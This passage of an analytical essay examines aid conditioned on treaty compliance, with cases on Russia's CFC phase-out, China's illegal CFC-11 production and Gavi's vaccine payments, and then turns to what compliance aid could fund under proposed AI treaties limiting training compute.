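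Buchanan thought that donors might escape the dilemma by handing the decision to an agent with fixed instructions. In 2000 the Swedish economist Jakob Svensson applied the idea to foreign aid and similarly argued that donors could do better by giving part of their budget to an agency less moved by poverty than they are.

In 2003, Svensson stressed a more mundane reason why donors pay even when countries miss their conditions. Donors usually set money aside for a particular country in advance, so an official who withholds it has nothing else to spend it on. Svensson proposed promising a total to a group of countries and letting each country's share depend on how well it does compared with the others. In the example, suppose donors could spend the withheld money elsewhere on something worth 2 to them. Withholding it from a government that made no effort is now worth 3, more than the 2 from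 paying. Paying a government that made the effort is still worth 6, more than the 5 from withholding, so both the threat to withhold and the promise to pay become believable.

The dilemma should be worst when the country in breach is a large polluter, because refusing to pay then does the most damage to what the donors care about. In 1992 Russia made about a tenth of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals and was the main supplier to its neighbours.

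### Russia asks for five more years

The Soviet Union joined the Protocol in 1988 as an industrial country. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, writes that Russia accepted the stricter London terms within a month of the Soviet Union's dissolution. The parties then brought the deadlines forward, and Russia had to stop making and using CFCs and several other chemicals by 1 January 1996.

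In October 1994 Russia warned the other parties that it would probably miss that date. In May 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in a statement saying the same, and the head of the Russian government followed with an official message. Russia wanted up to five more years, financial and technical help, and no new limits on its exports.

In its legal arguments, Russia said that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the original treaty, and that the law should take into account the Soviet collapse because it was beyond anyone's control. It also argued that the newer treaties on climate and biodiversity treated transition economies more gently. Werksman points out that Russia had itself ratified the London terms, and he thinks it used these arguments to win sympathy rather than to prepare to leave.

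Russia had a stronger complaint about fairness. It told the other parties that it was now poorer than many of the countries it was supposed to help. By some estimates its income per head was lower than Brazil's, yet Brazil could draw on the Multilateral Fund while Russia owed the Fund more than $54 million.

Russia had stayed within its limits through 1995, but it admitted that this was due to a slump in industrial output, not its own policies, so its earlier compliance was no evidence of effort. The admission also made its claim that it could not comply more believable, since a country that had never converted its factories could hardly do so in a few months.

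The treaty's technical panel studied what would happen without aid. The chair of its working group expected Russia to finish up to four years late. But the panel also recognised that "doing nothing could speed up the phase out process", because companies that depended on the chemicals would go bankrupt in a shrinking market. It advised against doing nothing because thousands of people across the region could lose their jobs, and because the parties had supported other countries in difficulty. This is very close to Buchanan's dilemma, because the panel thought refusing aid might achieve the treaty's aim sooner but was unwilling to recommend the harm this would do to people in those countries.

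### The decision of December 1995

The five governments had meant to take their request directly to the Meeting of the Parties, where political bargaining would have mattered more. The Implementation Committee instead treated their statement as a report of their own noncompliance, and the parties endorsed this in *Decision VII/18*. The Committee noted that nothing in the Protocol allowed one party a later deadline. The Committee and Russia could not agree on monitoring and trade, so the Committee's draft went to the Meeting of the Parties without Russia's full support.

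The parties adopted the draft largely intact in December 1995, although Russia objected and demanded a vote. The Secretariat replied that when only one party objected, the practice was to adopt the decision by consensus and record the dissent. According to Werksman, the parties had done this only once before, when Japan had a technical reservation, and never to a country whose own conduct was at issue.

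The decision formally refused the grace period but largely granted it in practice. It set no new deadline but noted that Russia's phase-out would be gradual, continue well beyond 1996 and depend on aid.

The limits on exports were also ambiguous. Russia could keep supplying industrialised parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics, as long as they did not resell the chemicals. The decision did not mention direct sales to developing countries. Several developing countries had wanted to ban those sales, and some of them competed with Russia for customers. Russia accused the parties of choosing the harshest measure before trying milder ones. By February 1996, however, it had told the Secretariat that it was restricting exports to developing countries and using licences to stop resale.

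Under the most important clause for aid, payment should depend on settling any questions about Russia's reports or actions with the Implementation Committee. Belarus and Ukraine received the same clause. Victor describes the Committee as the arbiter of whether the Global Environment Facility paid. This was roughly the delegation that Buchanan and Svensson had in mind, since the Committee judged Russia's conduct but did not manage the money. The Facility's representative told the Committee that the Facility was waiting for advice on Russia's documents before going ahead.

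### Three tranches

The Facility planned to give Russia $60 million in three tranches. The second tranche could go ahead only after Russia's answers and plans had satisfied the Committee or the Secretariat. The figures below come from the *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) by the World Bank, which ran the project for the Facility.

| Tranche | What preceded the money | Planned in 1996 ($ million) | Spent by 2004 ($ million) |
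|---|---|---|---|
| First | Russia was to give the parties its phase-out programme and its plans for its unpaid contributions to the Multilateral Fund | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Second | The Ozone Secretariat was to confirm that Russia had answered the Committee's questions satisfactorily | 35.0 | 18.8 |
| Third | The World Bank reported on progress under the earlier tranches and attached government resolutions banning production | 16.4 | 27.2 |

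The known conditions for the first two tranches called for documents and answers, so Russia could meet them without phasing out any ozone-depleting substances. The papers for the last tranche, the World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substances Consumption Phase-Out Project*, were tied more closely to actual reductions because they included the production ban.

The Facility's Council admitted the first projects to its programme in May 1995, before the parties had decided what to do about Russia. It then put further ozone projects on hold. This hold is the clearest instance in this case of a funder holding money back. Werksman explains it mainly by developing countries' fear that transition economies would drain the Facility's funds while failing to pay into the Multilateral Fund. Svensson's argument would predict such a hold, because others also had a claim on the money.

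The hold ended in 1996, when the Council approved the second tranche on condition that the Committee got the answers it wanted. The Facility's chief executive did not endorse the detailed projects until May 1998, but this delay was probably not a punishment. The World Bank had to examine each factory's finances while much of Russian industry was collapsing, and it dropped several firms it did not expect to survive.

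The threat did improve Russia's reporting. The Committee had repeatedly asked Russia for its baseline data, or at least estimates, and had received neither. Russia supplied the full data once the Committee made them a condition of approving its plan. By 1997 it was reporting the suppliers, buyers and types of chemical in its 1996 trade. In UNEP's *Decision IX/31*, the parties also thanked some of the countries Russia had named for clarifying the figures.

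Russia's record on the chemicals themselves was much worse. UNEP's *Decision X/26* put its 1996 consumption at 13,955 tonnes, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, when the limit was zero apart from exempted uses. Russia expected to remain in breach until at least 2000. It agreed to interim targets but missed those for 1999 and 2000, according to UNEP's *Decision XIV/35*. The Facility nevertheless approved the third tranche in May 1999 and added projects in May 2000 and November 2001. It probably gave some of these approvals before Russia's figures for the year were in, and so without knowing that a target had been missed, but it had known since 1996 that Russia was over its treaty limit.

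Russia lost about $7.7 million of the grant. The World Bank blames this mainly on slow decisions at the natural resources ministry between 2001 and 2003, when sixteen more small projects were ready and approved. Russia had already stopped making the main chemicals by then, so the loss cannot have made it comply.

Russia ended production of CFCs and halons in December 2000, five years after the binding deadline of January 1996. It had requested a five-year extension, which the parties refused. The World Bank describes Russia as only about a year late, but it appears to be counting from the older London deadline.

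Stopping the money might not have brought the date forward. Russia was answering the Committee's questions and passing new controls, and in UNEP's *Decision VIII/25* the parties noted its "considerable progress". The Facility's threat also could not have had much influence on the factories that made the chemicals, because the Facility was not offering them anything at first.

### Closing the factories

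The original project paid only firms that used the chemicals, such as makers of aerosols and refrigerators, and left the producers to the Russian government. This was a mistake, because users had little reason to convert while cheap CFCs were still on sale. The World Bank therefore organised a separate fund of about $26 million to compensate seven producers for closing permanently. The Facility was the largest donor, contributing $7.8 million. The producers dismantled their capacity by mid-2001, and the bank verified the closure in 2002 and checked again in 2003 and 2004.

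While donors were arranging this, production doubled, from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 18,778 in 1999 and 28,975 in 2000. The producers may have been building up stocks to sell after the ban, and the bank expected some stocks to last until the end of 2005. The fall of the rouble in 1998 had also made Russian goods cheaper abroad. Owners may also have raised production to make what they were giving up look more valuable. The production figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

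The surge in output made the results look better than they were. The World Bank credited the Facility with a share of the factories' output in their last year, proportional to its share of the money. As output rose, the Facility's expected credit went from 5,912 tonnes to 9,122, although its planned contribution stayed at $8.5 million. The closure cost about $0.90 per kilogram measured against output in 2000, or about $1.85 measured against output in 1998. Even the higher figure is well below the $4.49 per kilogram that the Facility spent on converting users.

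### What the evaluations concluded

The World Bank rated the project's outcome satisfactory and the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory. Ranja reviewed the bank's report for the Facility's evaluation office in *GEF EO Terminal Evaluation Review Form for OPS4*. He agreed with the outcome rating but complained that the bank had merged the three tranches, so nobody could judge the last and largest one separately. The project finished two and a half years late, partly because the government's commitment had weakened.

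The firms that used the chemicals eliminated about 9,000 tonnes a year, or 59% of the original target of 15,354. They fell short partly because they had already shrunk before they converted, which left less to eliminate. The bank reports a total of 17,645 tonnes, but that includes 8,611 tonnes of production, and the target covered only consumption.

Russia's consumption of ozone-depleting substances fell 71%, from 48,929 tonnes in 1992 to 13,955 in 1996, and the GEF grant took effect only in September 1996. Across the region, too, economic collapse caused most of the reduction before most of the aid arrived. The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009) covers 18 transition economies that received nearly $183 million. Their consumption fell from about 304,000 tonnes in 1986 to about 21,000 by 1996.

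The evaluators argue that the aid mattered because it stopped consumption from growing again as the economies recovered. They credit it with eliminating about 19,260 tonnes a year, nearly all of the remaining fall up to 2007. This surely gives the aid too much credit. They had no comparison group of transition economies without aid. They also could not trace the effect of funding over time, because only the World Bank could tell them how much it had spent each year.

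Their basic argument is still plausible, and the doubling of Russian production supports it. Doing nothing would have worked only as long as industry stayed depressed. Once demand returned, factories still able to sell cheap CFCs would have been a serious problem, and paying to close them is the part of the programme most likely to have been additional.

The case for the grants to users is weaker. The World Bank believes that few of the main firms it funded would have survived without the project, since their old technology would have been useless once legal supplies ran out. If so, those firms would have gone bankrupt and stopped using the chemicals anyway. The grants saved jobs and factories, as the panel had intended, which was a considerable benefit in some poor regions but a separate one from protecting the ozone layer.

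The evaluations also contain some direct evidence of moral hazard:

- The World Bank concluded that its generous support for the project office had let the government withdraw its own resources. It recorded no direct government funding at all, and thought in hindsight that it should have required a matching contribution.
- The Facility's evaluators found that the grants to two aerosol makers assumed a capacity of 20 million cans a year, when the firms had made 4.3 million and 6 million in 1996.
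- Altaivitaminy, a drug company, accepted new equipment and went on using CFCs. The bank had spent about $821,000 on this project and wanted at least part of it back from the government.

The firms that did best had put in substantial money of their own, and on time. The bank concluded that future projects should release grants only as firms completed their own share of the work. Threatening to withhold a firm's grant would be much more believable than threatening to stop a national programme, because a donor can refuse one aerosol maker and give the money to another factory without giving up on the country's phase-out.

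The prospect of joining the European Union also seems to have mattered. Membership was worth far more than any ozone grant, and candidates had to adopt the Union's laws to get it. The Facility's evaluators found that the transition economies that joined usually had the necessary laws in place before their projects began or soon afterwards, and kept tightening them. Several of the others let their ozone offices decline when the grants ended. But the countries that joined also tended to have stronger administrations, so accession may not explain all of the difference.

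### Why Mauritania gave way and Russia did not

Mauritania had persistently failed to report its baseline data. The Implementation Committee then recommended removing its Article 5 status, which would have ended its access to the Multilateral Fund's money and to the later deadlines. Mauritania sent the data within days, when a draft decision was about to go before the Meeting of the Parties.

The most obvious difference between the reporting rule and Russia's case is cost. Countries could meet the reporting rule with estimates, which the Fund usually paid for, while Russia had to convert or close a large part of its chemical industry. The technical panel doubted that the Facility's likely grants would be enough to give Russia its own supply of substitutes.

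A threat to withhold money is also harder to keep believable when compliance takes longer. A ministry can send a table of figures in a week, so the threat to Mauritania only had to be believable until the next meeting. Replacing factories takes years, during which donors' priorities change, ministers leave, and there is usually some progress that seems to justify one more payment. In Russia the ministry responsible for the project was reorganised almost continuously, so officials often had to keep promises that others had made.

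The donors' interests probably mattered most. If the parties had cut off Mauritania, the ozone layer would hardly have suffered, and other countries would have learned that the parties enforced the rule. Cutting off Russia would have left a major producer with no outside money for closing its plants and a strong motive to sell abroad. European officials were already worried about smuggling. The parties also wanted Russia to stay in the treaty because its neighbours depended on it for supplies.

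Victor finds that the Committee had a direct influence only where countries could comply fairly easily. Russia's behaviour fits this finding closely. Under the same threat, its government produced its missing data and restricted its exports but missed its targets for ending production. Comparing these responses avoids the problem of comparing two very different countries. Mauritania's example may also have led countries to test the parties less often, though Victor admits that such deterrence is very hard to measure.

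The Russian tranches show the limits of breaking a large duty into small ones, each cheap enough for the threat of withholding money to work. Russia completed the steps that called for plans and figures, but these did not add up to a phase-out. Funding began to achieve the phase-out only when donors paid the producers themselves to close.

### Sharing out money by performance

The Facility later adopted a system much like the competition that Svensson had recommended. In 2005, after strong pressure from the United States, its Council agreed on a formula for dividing most of its biodiversity and climate change money among countries. A revised formula replaced it in 2010 and also covered land degradation. Ozone projects stayed outside the formula.

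The formula scores each country by multiplying an estimate of the environmental benefits it could deliver by an index of its performance. The index relies mainly on the World Bank's rating of the country's environmental policies and institutions, and less on its general governance and the results of its past projects. In a simplified example, if two countries sharing $14 million could deliver equal benefits but score 4 and 3 for performance, they receive $8 million and $6 million. If the weaker one raises its score to 4, each receives $7 million. The money one country loses goes to the other, which should make it easier for the Facility to be firm.

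The incentive is weaker than the example suggests, because the index does not measure whether a country has kept its commitments under a particular treaty. A government can raise its score by improving its environmental policies, since the environmental rating made up about 70% of the performance index in the first version and 60% in the second. But the Facility could not have used a formula like this to decide what to do about Russia in 1999. The Facility also sets the shares at the start of a four-year period, so a government that does less in the second year generally keeps its allocation.

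Many developing countries objected from the beginning to a formula based on the World Bank's opinion of their institutions. They thought the parties to each treaty should decide who received money. They also argued that the formula favoured large, well-run countries over those that most needed help, as conditions on aid can. Under the first version of the formula, most countries had no allocation of their own and had to compete for a shared pool.

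The 2010 revision addressed some of these complaints. It gave every eligible country its own allocation, with a guaranteed minimum, and gave some weight to low income. This is fairer to small and poor countries, but it weakens the link between funding and performance. A country whose score entitles it to less than the minimum receives the minimum whether its score rises a little or falls.

That trade-off becomes harder when there is less money. Donors pledged $5.33 billion to the Facility for 2022–2026, but only a little over $4.5 billion for the current period. If the Facility keeps the guaranteed minimums at their old level, they will take up a larger share of the total and leave less to reward countries that do well.

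## Whether milestones can be checked

A fund that is willing to withhold money still has to know when a country has missed a milestone. Most of its information comes from the government it is paying, or from firms and officials who answer to that government. If the fund cannot tell whether a country has met a milestone or only reported meeting it, a strict condition may make the country's reports more favorable without improving its conduct as much.

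### What different milestones can hide

A milestone can refer to an input, an activity, an output or an outcome. Each leaves room for a different kind of deception.

| Kind of milestone | Example | Who could falsify it | What could expose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A ministry spends $2 million on customs equipment | The ministry or its suppliers, with inflated invoices | An audit and a count of the equipment |
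| Activity | Parliament passes a licensing law | Hardly anyone can fake the law, but officials can leave it unenforced | A check on how officials handle real shipments |
| Output | A factory dismantles its CFC line | The owner, by hiding or rebuilding the equipment | Unannounced visits and sales records |
| Outcome | National emissions fall | Officials, if the figure comes from their own statistics | Measurements by someone else, such as air samples |

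Inputs, such as money spent, are the easiest milestones to audit, but they are little evidence of results. Altaivitaminy, a Russian drug company, accepted new equipment and kept using CFCs. It would have passed any check on whether the money had been spent.

Activities can also be reported as complete when they achieve little. The Protocol requires every party to license its trade in controlled substances. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) cites an Ozone Secretariat review of 100 national licensing systems. Only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, which the treaty demands, and only 25 were fully electronic and linked to customs clearance. Some systems may be better than their descriptions, but a government only has to report that it has set one up, and nobody is responsible for confirming that it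 works.

Outputs are more convincing because an inspector can see that a production line is gone. But a fund can verify every closure it paid for while production continues on someone else's new line, which the inspector cannot see.

Milestones based on outcomes are closest to what donors want, but they expose the recipient to bad luck. A government that does everything it promised could lose its grant because smugglers found a new route. The outcome measured may also differ from what the treaty requires. The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption, but atmospheric monitoring detects emissions. Old insulation foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so a country that stopped using the chemical years ago will still emit some.

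### CFC-11 in eastern China

In 1999 the Executive Committee agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. It later approved about $54 million more to help foam makers stop using CFC-11, which created the bubbles in their insulation. China reported that it had ended almost all CFC production in 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported evidence in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The agency samples the air at stations around the world. Because CFC-11 breaks down at a fairly well-known rate, scientists can calculate from its concentration how much is still entering the atmosphere. The concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but then the decline slowed by about half.

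Shifting winds could have caused part of the slowdown in CFC-11's decline, and leaks from old foam could in principle have grown. Montzka's team thought new production was more likely, because the leaks would have had to increase very suddenly. They suspected the source was in East Asia, because air that reached Mauna Loa with extra CFC-11 also carried other industrial gases from that region.

*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that the campaign group EIA bought chemical samples online from Chinese suppliers and had them tested. The samples contained CFC-11, already mixed into the liquid that factories use to make rigid foam. By November, EIA had found that 18 of the 22 companies it interviewed, in ten provinces, used CFC-11 as their main foaming agent, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*.

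EIA suspected that other rules had made the banned chemical attractive again. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and in 2013 it began phasing out HCFC-141b, the legal substitute, whose price then rose. If EIA was right, the HCFC phase-out the Fund was paying for helped undo part of the CFC phase-out it had already funded.

In a 2019 paper, also in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the source of much of the increase. They used frequent measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. When the wind blows from the mainland, the instruments detect spikes of pollution, which a model of the winds can trace back to a region. The additional gas came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise.

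Nobody has fully explained the rest. Yang notes that few stations cover the remainder of Asia, Africa or South America, and that the stations at Gosan and Hateruma cover only the eastern part of China.

Two more papers in *Nature* in 2021, one by Montzka's group and one by Sunyoung Park and colleagues, found that emissions had fallen again. The margins in the table are the scientists' own.

| Estimate | Published | Tonnes of CFC-11 a year |
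|---|---|---|
| Global increase after 2012 (Montzka) | 2018 | 13,000 ± 5,000 |
| China's average emissions, 2012–2017 (EIA) | 2018 | 10,307–12,165 |
| Increase in eastern China from 2008–2012 to 2014–2017 (Rigby) | 2019 | 7,000 ± 3,000 |
| Global fall from 2018 to 2019 (Montzka) | 2021 | 18,000 ± 6,000 |
| Fall in eastern China from 2014–2017 to 2019 (Park) | 2021 | 10,000 ± 3,000 |

The margins of error are wide enough that the true increase in eastern China could have been 4,000 tonnes or 10,000, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone calculating a fine. EIA had to extrapolate from a few companies, so its figures cannot be nearly as precise as they look. But the case for a rise and a fall does not depend on any single figure, and the estimates came from different stations and methods.

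### How China and the Fund responded

In its first public response, at a meeting in July 2018, China's delegation accepted the *Nature* paper as serious science but condemned EIA's report as "baseless accusations". It said that investigators had followed up on all 19 firms EIA had named, and that they had cleared nine, were waiting for test results on one and were still investigating the rest.

By November, China's delegation had changed its tone and admitted that the country had an "extremely weak" system for monitoring the chemicals. Between August and October, inspectors had visited 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and uncovered two illegal production sites with 29.9 tonnes of it. They used portable detectors in a second national campaign in 2019.

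Japan had warned in July that it might be hard to keep supporting the Fund at the same level if recipients were still producing CFC-11. The parties asked the Secretariat to consult the Fund about how to respond to illegal production. Climate Home News suggested that this consultation could lead to either financial penalties or more aid.

The Executive Committee asked China to report on its progress, and in November 2019 China described its inspections and new controls. Yang writes that China avoided both a formal finding of responsibility and a penalty.

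The Committee had no good penalty available. It had approved the CFC grants many years earlier, and the fine in China's later agreement applied to HCFCs. At that agreement's rate of $160 per kilogram, 7,000 tonnes of CFC-11 would have cost China about $1.1 billion a year, more than the Fund's budget for any three-year period. The Committee could have held up new HCFC money instead, but that would have slowed a phase-out China was carrying out on schedule and punished the government just as it was cracking down.

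### Weak control or tolerance

Much of the evidence suggests that the government had little control over the foam industry. China had consolidated legal production of ozone-depleting chemicals into about 50 companies, which it inspected often, but foam-making was spread over many small firms. Officers had to test the liquid to find CFC-11 in it, and they had neither the equipment nor the procedures to do so because they did not expect anyone to go back to a banned chemical. Until September 2019, it was unclear whether China's rule against producing without a permit covered substances it had already phased out. The three production sites that inspectors found were small and clandestine, so the larger factories the Fund had paid to close may well have stayed closed.

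A 2016 government document found by EIA is strong evidence that authorities in Shandong, one of the provinces to which scientists later traced the emissions, knew about large-scale illegal activity. It does not show that Beijing knew or that anyone had decided to let the activity continue. Officials may have written the document while trying to stop it.

The small amount found is also suspicious. The 29.9 tonnes were less than a day's worth of the global increase, and inspectors found CFC-11 at under 1% of the firms they visited, while EIA had found it at 82%. But the two samples are hardly comparable, because EIA went looking for likely offenders and says that much of the production came from unregistered businesses, which inspectors working from a list of registered companies would miss. Publicity had also given firms weeks to hide their stocks.

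The government ended most of the emissions within about a year, which is consistent with either reading. It could perhaps have done so sooner had it wanted to, or it may equally have acted as soon as somebody told it where to look. Park's team found that emissions of two related chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, had dropped a year or two before those of CFC-11. Illegal production may therefore have been shrinking before the scandal broke, perhaps because some officials had already begun to act.

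On balance, the evidence best fits weak national control combined with tolerance in some places. Control may have been weak partly because China had already reported the end of production and taken the money for ending it, so its officials had little to gain from checking whether production had resumed. A fund can address this by paying for checks as well as closure, and by continuing to pay for checks after the last tranche.

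### When money depends on the figures

Reported figures can also change without anyone making an illegal product. Kuwait's and Lebanon's corrections of 1995 brought both countries back under the limit for Article 5 status. Small corrections can have this effect. Suppose a country uses 900 weighted tonnes of CFCs and halons. If its population is 2.9 million, it uses 0.31 kilograms per head and exceeds the limit of 0.3, but if its population is 3.1 million, it uses 0.29 and qualifies. A 7% change in the population estimate therefore determines whether the country can draw on the Fund or must pay into it.

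Lebanon and Kuwait both had believable explanations. Lebanon had not held a census since 1932 and had been through a long civil war, so its population was not well known. The Secretariat normally used United Nations population estimates, but Lebanon offered different ones from the World Bank, rather than figures of its own. Small errors in halon data like Kuwait's matter because a tonne of the most damaging halon counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11.

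The procedure would have produced the same result if the explanations had been false. When population figures conflicted, the Implementation Committee advised using the party's own. Victor found that the Secretariat asked governments about figures that looked unreasonable, but that no party had formally challenged another's data and the Committee had never used its power to check any. In 1994, before either case came up, some members suspected that countries were manipulating data to stay under the threshold and argued for rules on corrections.

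Selective correction can bias the data even if every government is honest. Suppose countries make random mistakes, half of them too high and half too low. A country that loses money from its mistake has a good reason to look for it, while one that gains may never look. After a few years, the remaining errors will mostly favour the countries that made them. Belize's request for a lower HFC baseline shows that some governments do report errors that favour them, but a fund would be unwise to rely on this.

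The parties have since made baselines harder to correct. A country that wants to change its baseline has had to take its case to the Committee since 2001, and a 2003 decision sets out how it must support the request. When Armenia's evidence fell short, the Committee offered it an independent check of the baseline years, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *list of implementation committee recommendations*. Offering that alternative seems fair to a country with poor records.

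### Payments for vaccinated children

The ozone cases are too few to show how far payments distort reporting in general. Vaccination is a better test, because household surveys provide a second set of figures for many countries. Gavi, founded in 2000, is an alliance of governments, international agencies and private donors that buys vaccines for poor countries. It paid governments $20 for each additional child who received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and relied on the governments' own counts.

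In a 2008 paper in *The Lancet*, Stephen Lim and colleagues compared countries' reported vaccination counts with surveys in which interviewers question parents and look at vaccination cards. By 2006, the 51 countries receiving Gavi's payments had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million (range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid out $290 million, while the survey figures would have justified about $150 million.

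Over-reporting predated the payments. Lim's team found large gaps between official and survey figures during the United Nations vaccination drive of the 1980s, when governments had prestige at stake but received no payment per child. Surveys also contain errors, because parents forget vaccinations and lose cards. But the gap widened significantly once the payments began.

Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman later looked at measles vaccination, which Gavi's bonus did not cover, in *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (2015), a study of African statistics. The official measles figures did not diverge from the surveys in the same way, as they should have if clinics had simply become worse at keeping records.

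Gavi required auditors to recount the records in a sample of clinics and compare them with the totals governments had reported. A recount can reveal that a ministry inflated its clinics' figures, but not that a nurse recorded doses she never gave. China's agreement on HCFCs had a similar weakness because its verifiers worked from official records.

Sandefur and Glassman also show that a government may itself be deceived. When Kenya abolished primary school fees in 2003 and began funding schools per pupil, official enrolment figures rose sharply, but surveys showed little change. Schools had a reason to exaggerate their numbers to the ministry, which could then pass them on to donors in good faith. A false report is therefore poor evidence of strategic noncompliance by the government that submits it.

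Paying according to the surveys is an obvious but limited remedy, because they are slow and imprecise. A simple random survey of 1,000 children that finds 70% vaccinated has a margin of error of almost three percentage points, and the margin on the change between two such surveys is about four. Two surveys of this size could not confirm that a country had raised its coverage by two points in a year. A fund can still use surveys to catch gross exaggeration, and perhaps to decide which countries' reports to trust for smaller gains between surveys.

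Over-reporting also does not mean the money was wasted. If the payments produced all 7.4 million additional vaccinations, Gavi paid about $39 for each, which may still have been a bargain. But some of those children would surely have been vaccinated anyway, so the price of each vaccination the payments did produce was higher.

### Attempts to strengthen the checks

Since 2018, China has introduced national standards for detecting the chemicals in industrial products, rewards for whistleblowers, and monitoring of carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFCs. In 2024 it raised its penalties substantially. Yang still thinks China relies too much on quotas and registration, and too little on independent monitoring.

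The parties as a whole have moved more slowly. Trade data offer an easy check, because an exporter's report of where its chemicals went should match the importer's report of where they came from, so both governments would have to misreport a shipment for the false records to match. But reporting the source country is voluntary, and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) found that between 79 and 87 parties a year had not done so since 2019. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed better licensing, data reporting and action against illegal trade but could not agree on a decision, even about tools for voluntary use. One dispute, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), was over whether the Secretariat should report on online marketplaces, where EIA had bought its samples.

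More atmospheric stations would be the most independent check. In 2019 the parties asked their scientific panel to identify gaps in the network, and in 2024 they set aside $400,000 to assess possible sites. By November 2025 their advisers had identified ten locations. The parties provided another $100,000 to continue the assessment, with the voluntary participation of the countries concerned, and asked the Executive Committee to consider paying for pilot projects (Ozone Secretariat, *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, 2025).

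The parties returned to the plan in July 2026 and again in Kigali that November, where they adopted no decision. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for host countries. EcoPortal mentions possible hosts' concerns about legal liability and protecting their data. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ground network tracking the ozone layer's recovery is shrinking. Not all of those stations measure CFCs, but the warning suggests that governments find it hard to keep paying for long-term measurements.

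Governments have some reason to be cautious about hosting monitoring stations, because the measurements can help identify who is responsible for emissions. In 2025 delegates argued over whether a decision on HFC-23 should mention eastern China, and Sollberger and colleagues report that the delegates removed the reference. The stations that exposed the CFC-11 emissions were in South Korea and Japan, so they did not need China's consent. Stations in regions that lack them would need the consent of governments whose emissions they might reveal.

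Even a complete monitoring network would produce results too late to decide most annual payments. Emissions that began to rise around 2013 became widely known only in 2018, and by then a fund paying yearly tranches would have made five payments. A fund could shorten the delay by paying for faster analysis, or withhold some money until the measurements are in. It would still need inspectors, since a station can trace a gas to a province but not to a factory.

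## What compliance aid would pay for in an AI treaty

As of early December 2026, no AI treaty has a fund to help parties comply. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights sets broad principles, and the leading powers are still far from agreeing on anything stricter. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. It also quotes the White House science adviser, who told the Security Council in September that international talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The same week, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged governments to work towards a common framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to People's Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

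Any account of what compliance aid would pay for has to start from researchers' draft treaties and from hypothetical funds.

### What members would have to do

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers, so governments may be able to count them.

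Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. For smaller runs above 10²² operations, they would have to hand over the code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, each member would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. The member would also submit a register of the chips in these clusters, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips, even within the country. Other clauses would restrict some AI research and keep chips away from countries outside the treaty.

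Most proposals would require less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews those published since 2023 and finds thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Some proposals would have governments license developers above the threshold, or make cloud computing companies identify their customers and report heavy users. Many also call for audits of models and of developers' security.

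A government that wanted to do all this might still be unable to do some of it.

| Duty | What a willing government might lack |
|---|---|
| Find and register large clusters | Import records, data on electricity use, and staff who can identify the hardware |
| Control trade in chips | Customs officers who recognise AI chips, and licences linked to customs clearance |
| License developers and check cloud customers | A law, a regulator, and technical staff whom companies could easily hire away |
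| Audit models and training runs | Experts who are scarce even in rich countries |
| Admit inspectors | Very little beyond the legal power to enter private buildings |

Any government can admit inspectors, just as any government can refrain from nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the example Chayes and Chayes used. A refusal would therefore be fairly good evidence of unwillingness. The other duties require a government to control private firms, and many governments have hardly begun. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) reports that 59% of member states, and 84% of the least-developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024. A strategy is only a document, but a government without one may have nobody in charge of AI.

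The least capable governments would often have little to control. Countries in the UN report's lowest tier of AI development have unreliable internet connections, unstable electricity and little computing power. Few could run a large data centre, so their registers might be empty. They would mainly need help showing that their registers were accurate and noticing if a foreign company started building a data centre.

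Some kinds of incapacity affect every country. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scher and colleagues think chips that can reliably report on their own use are probably two to five years of research away, so their draft relies on inspectors with physical access. A fund could pay for that research, but a grant to an individual member could not provide a method that has yet to be developed.

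### Kinds of aid

The aid falls into four broad groups: money, training, monitoring equipment, and access to computing power or AI models. The table divides the last group further because different kinds of access carry very different risks.

| Aid | Example | Could it serve a forbidden use? | Could donors take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
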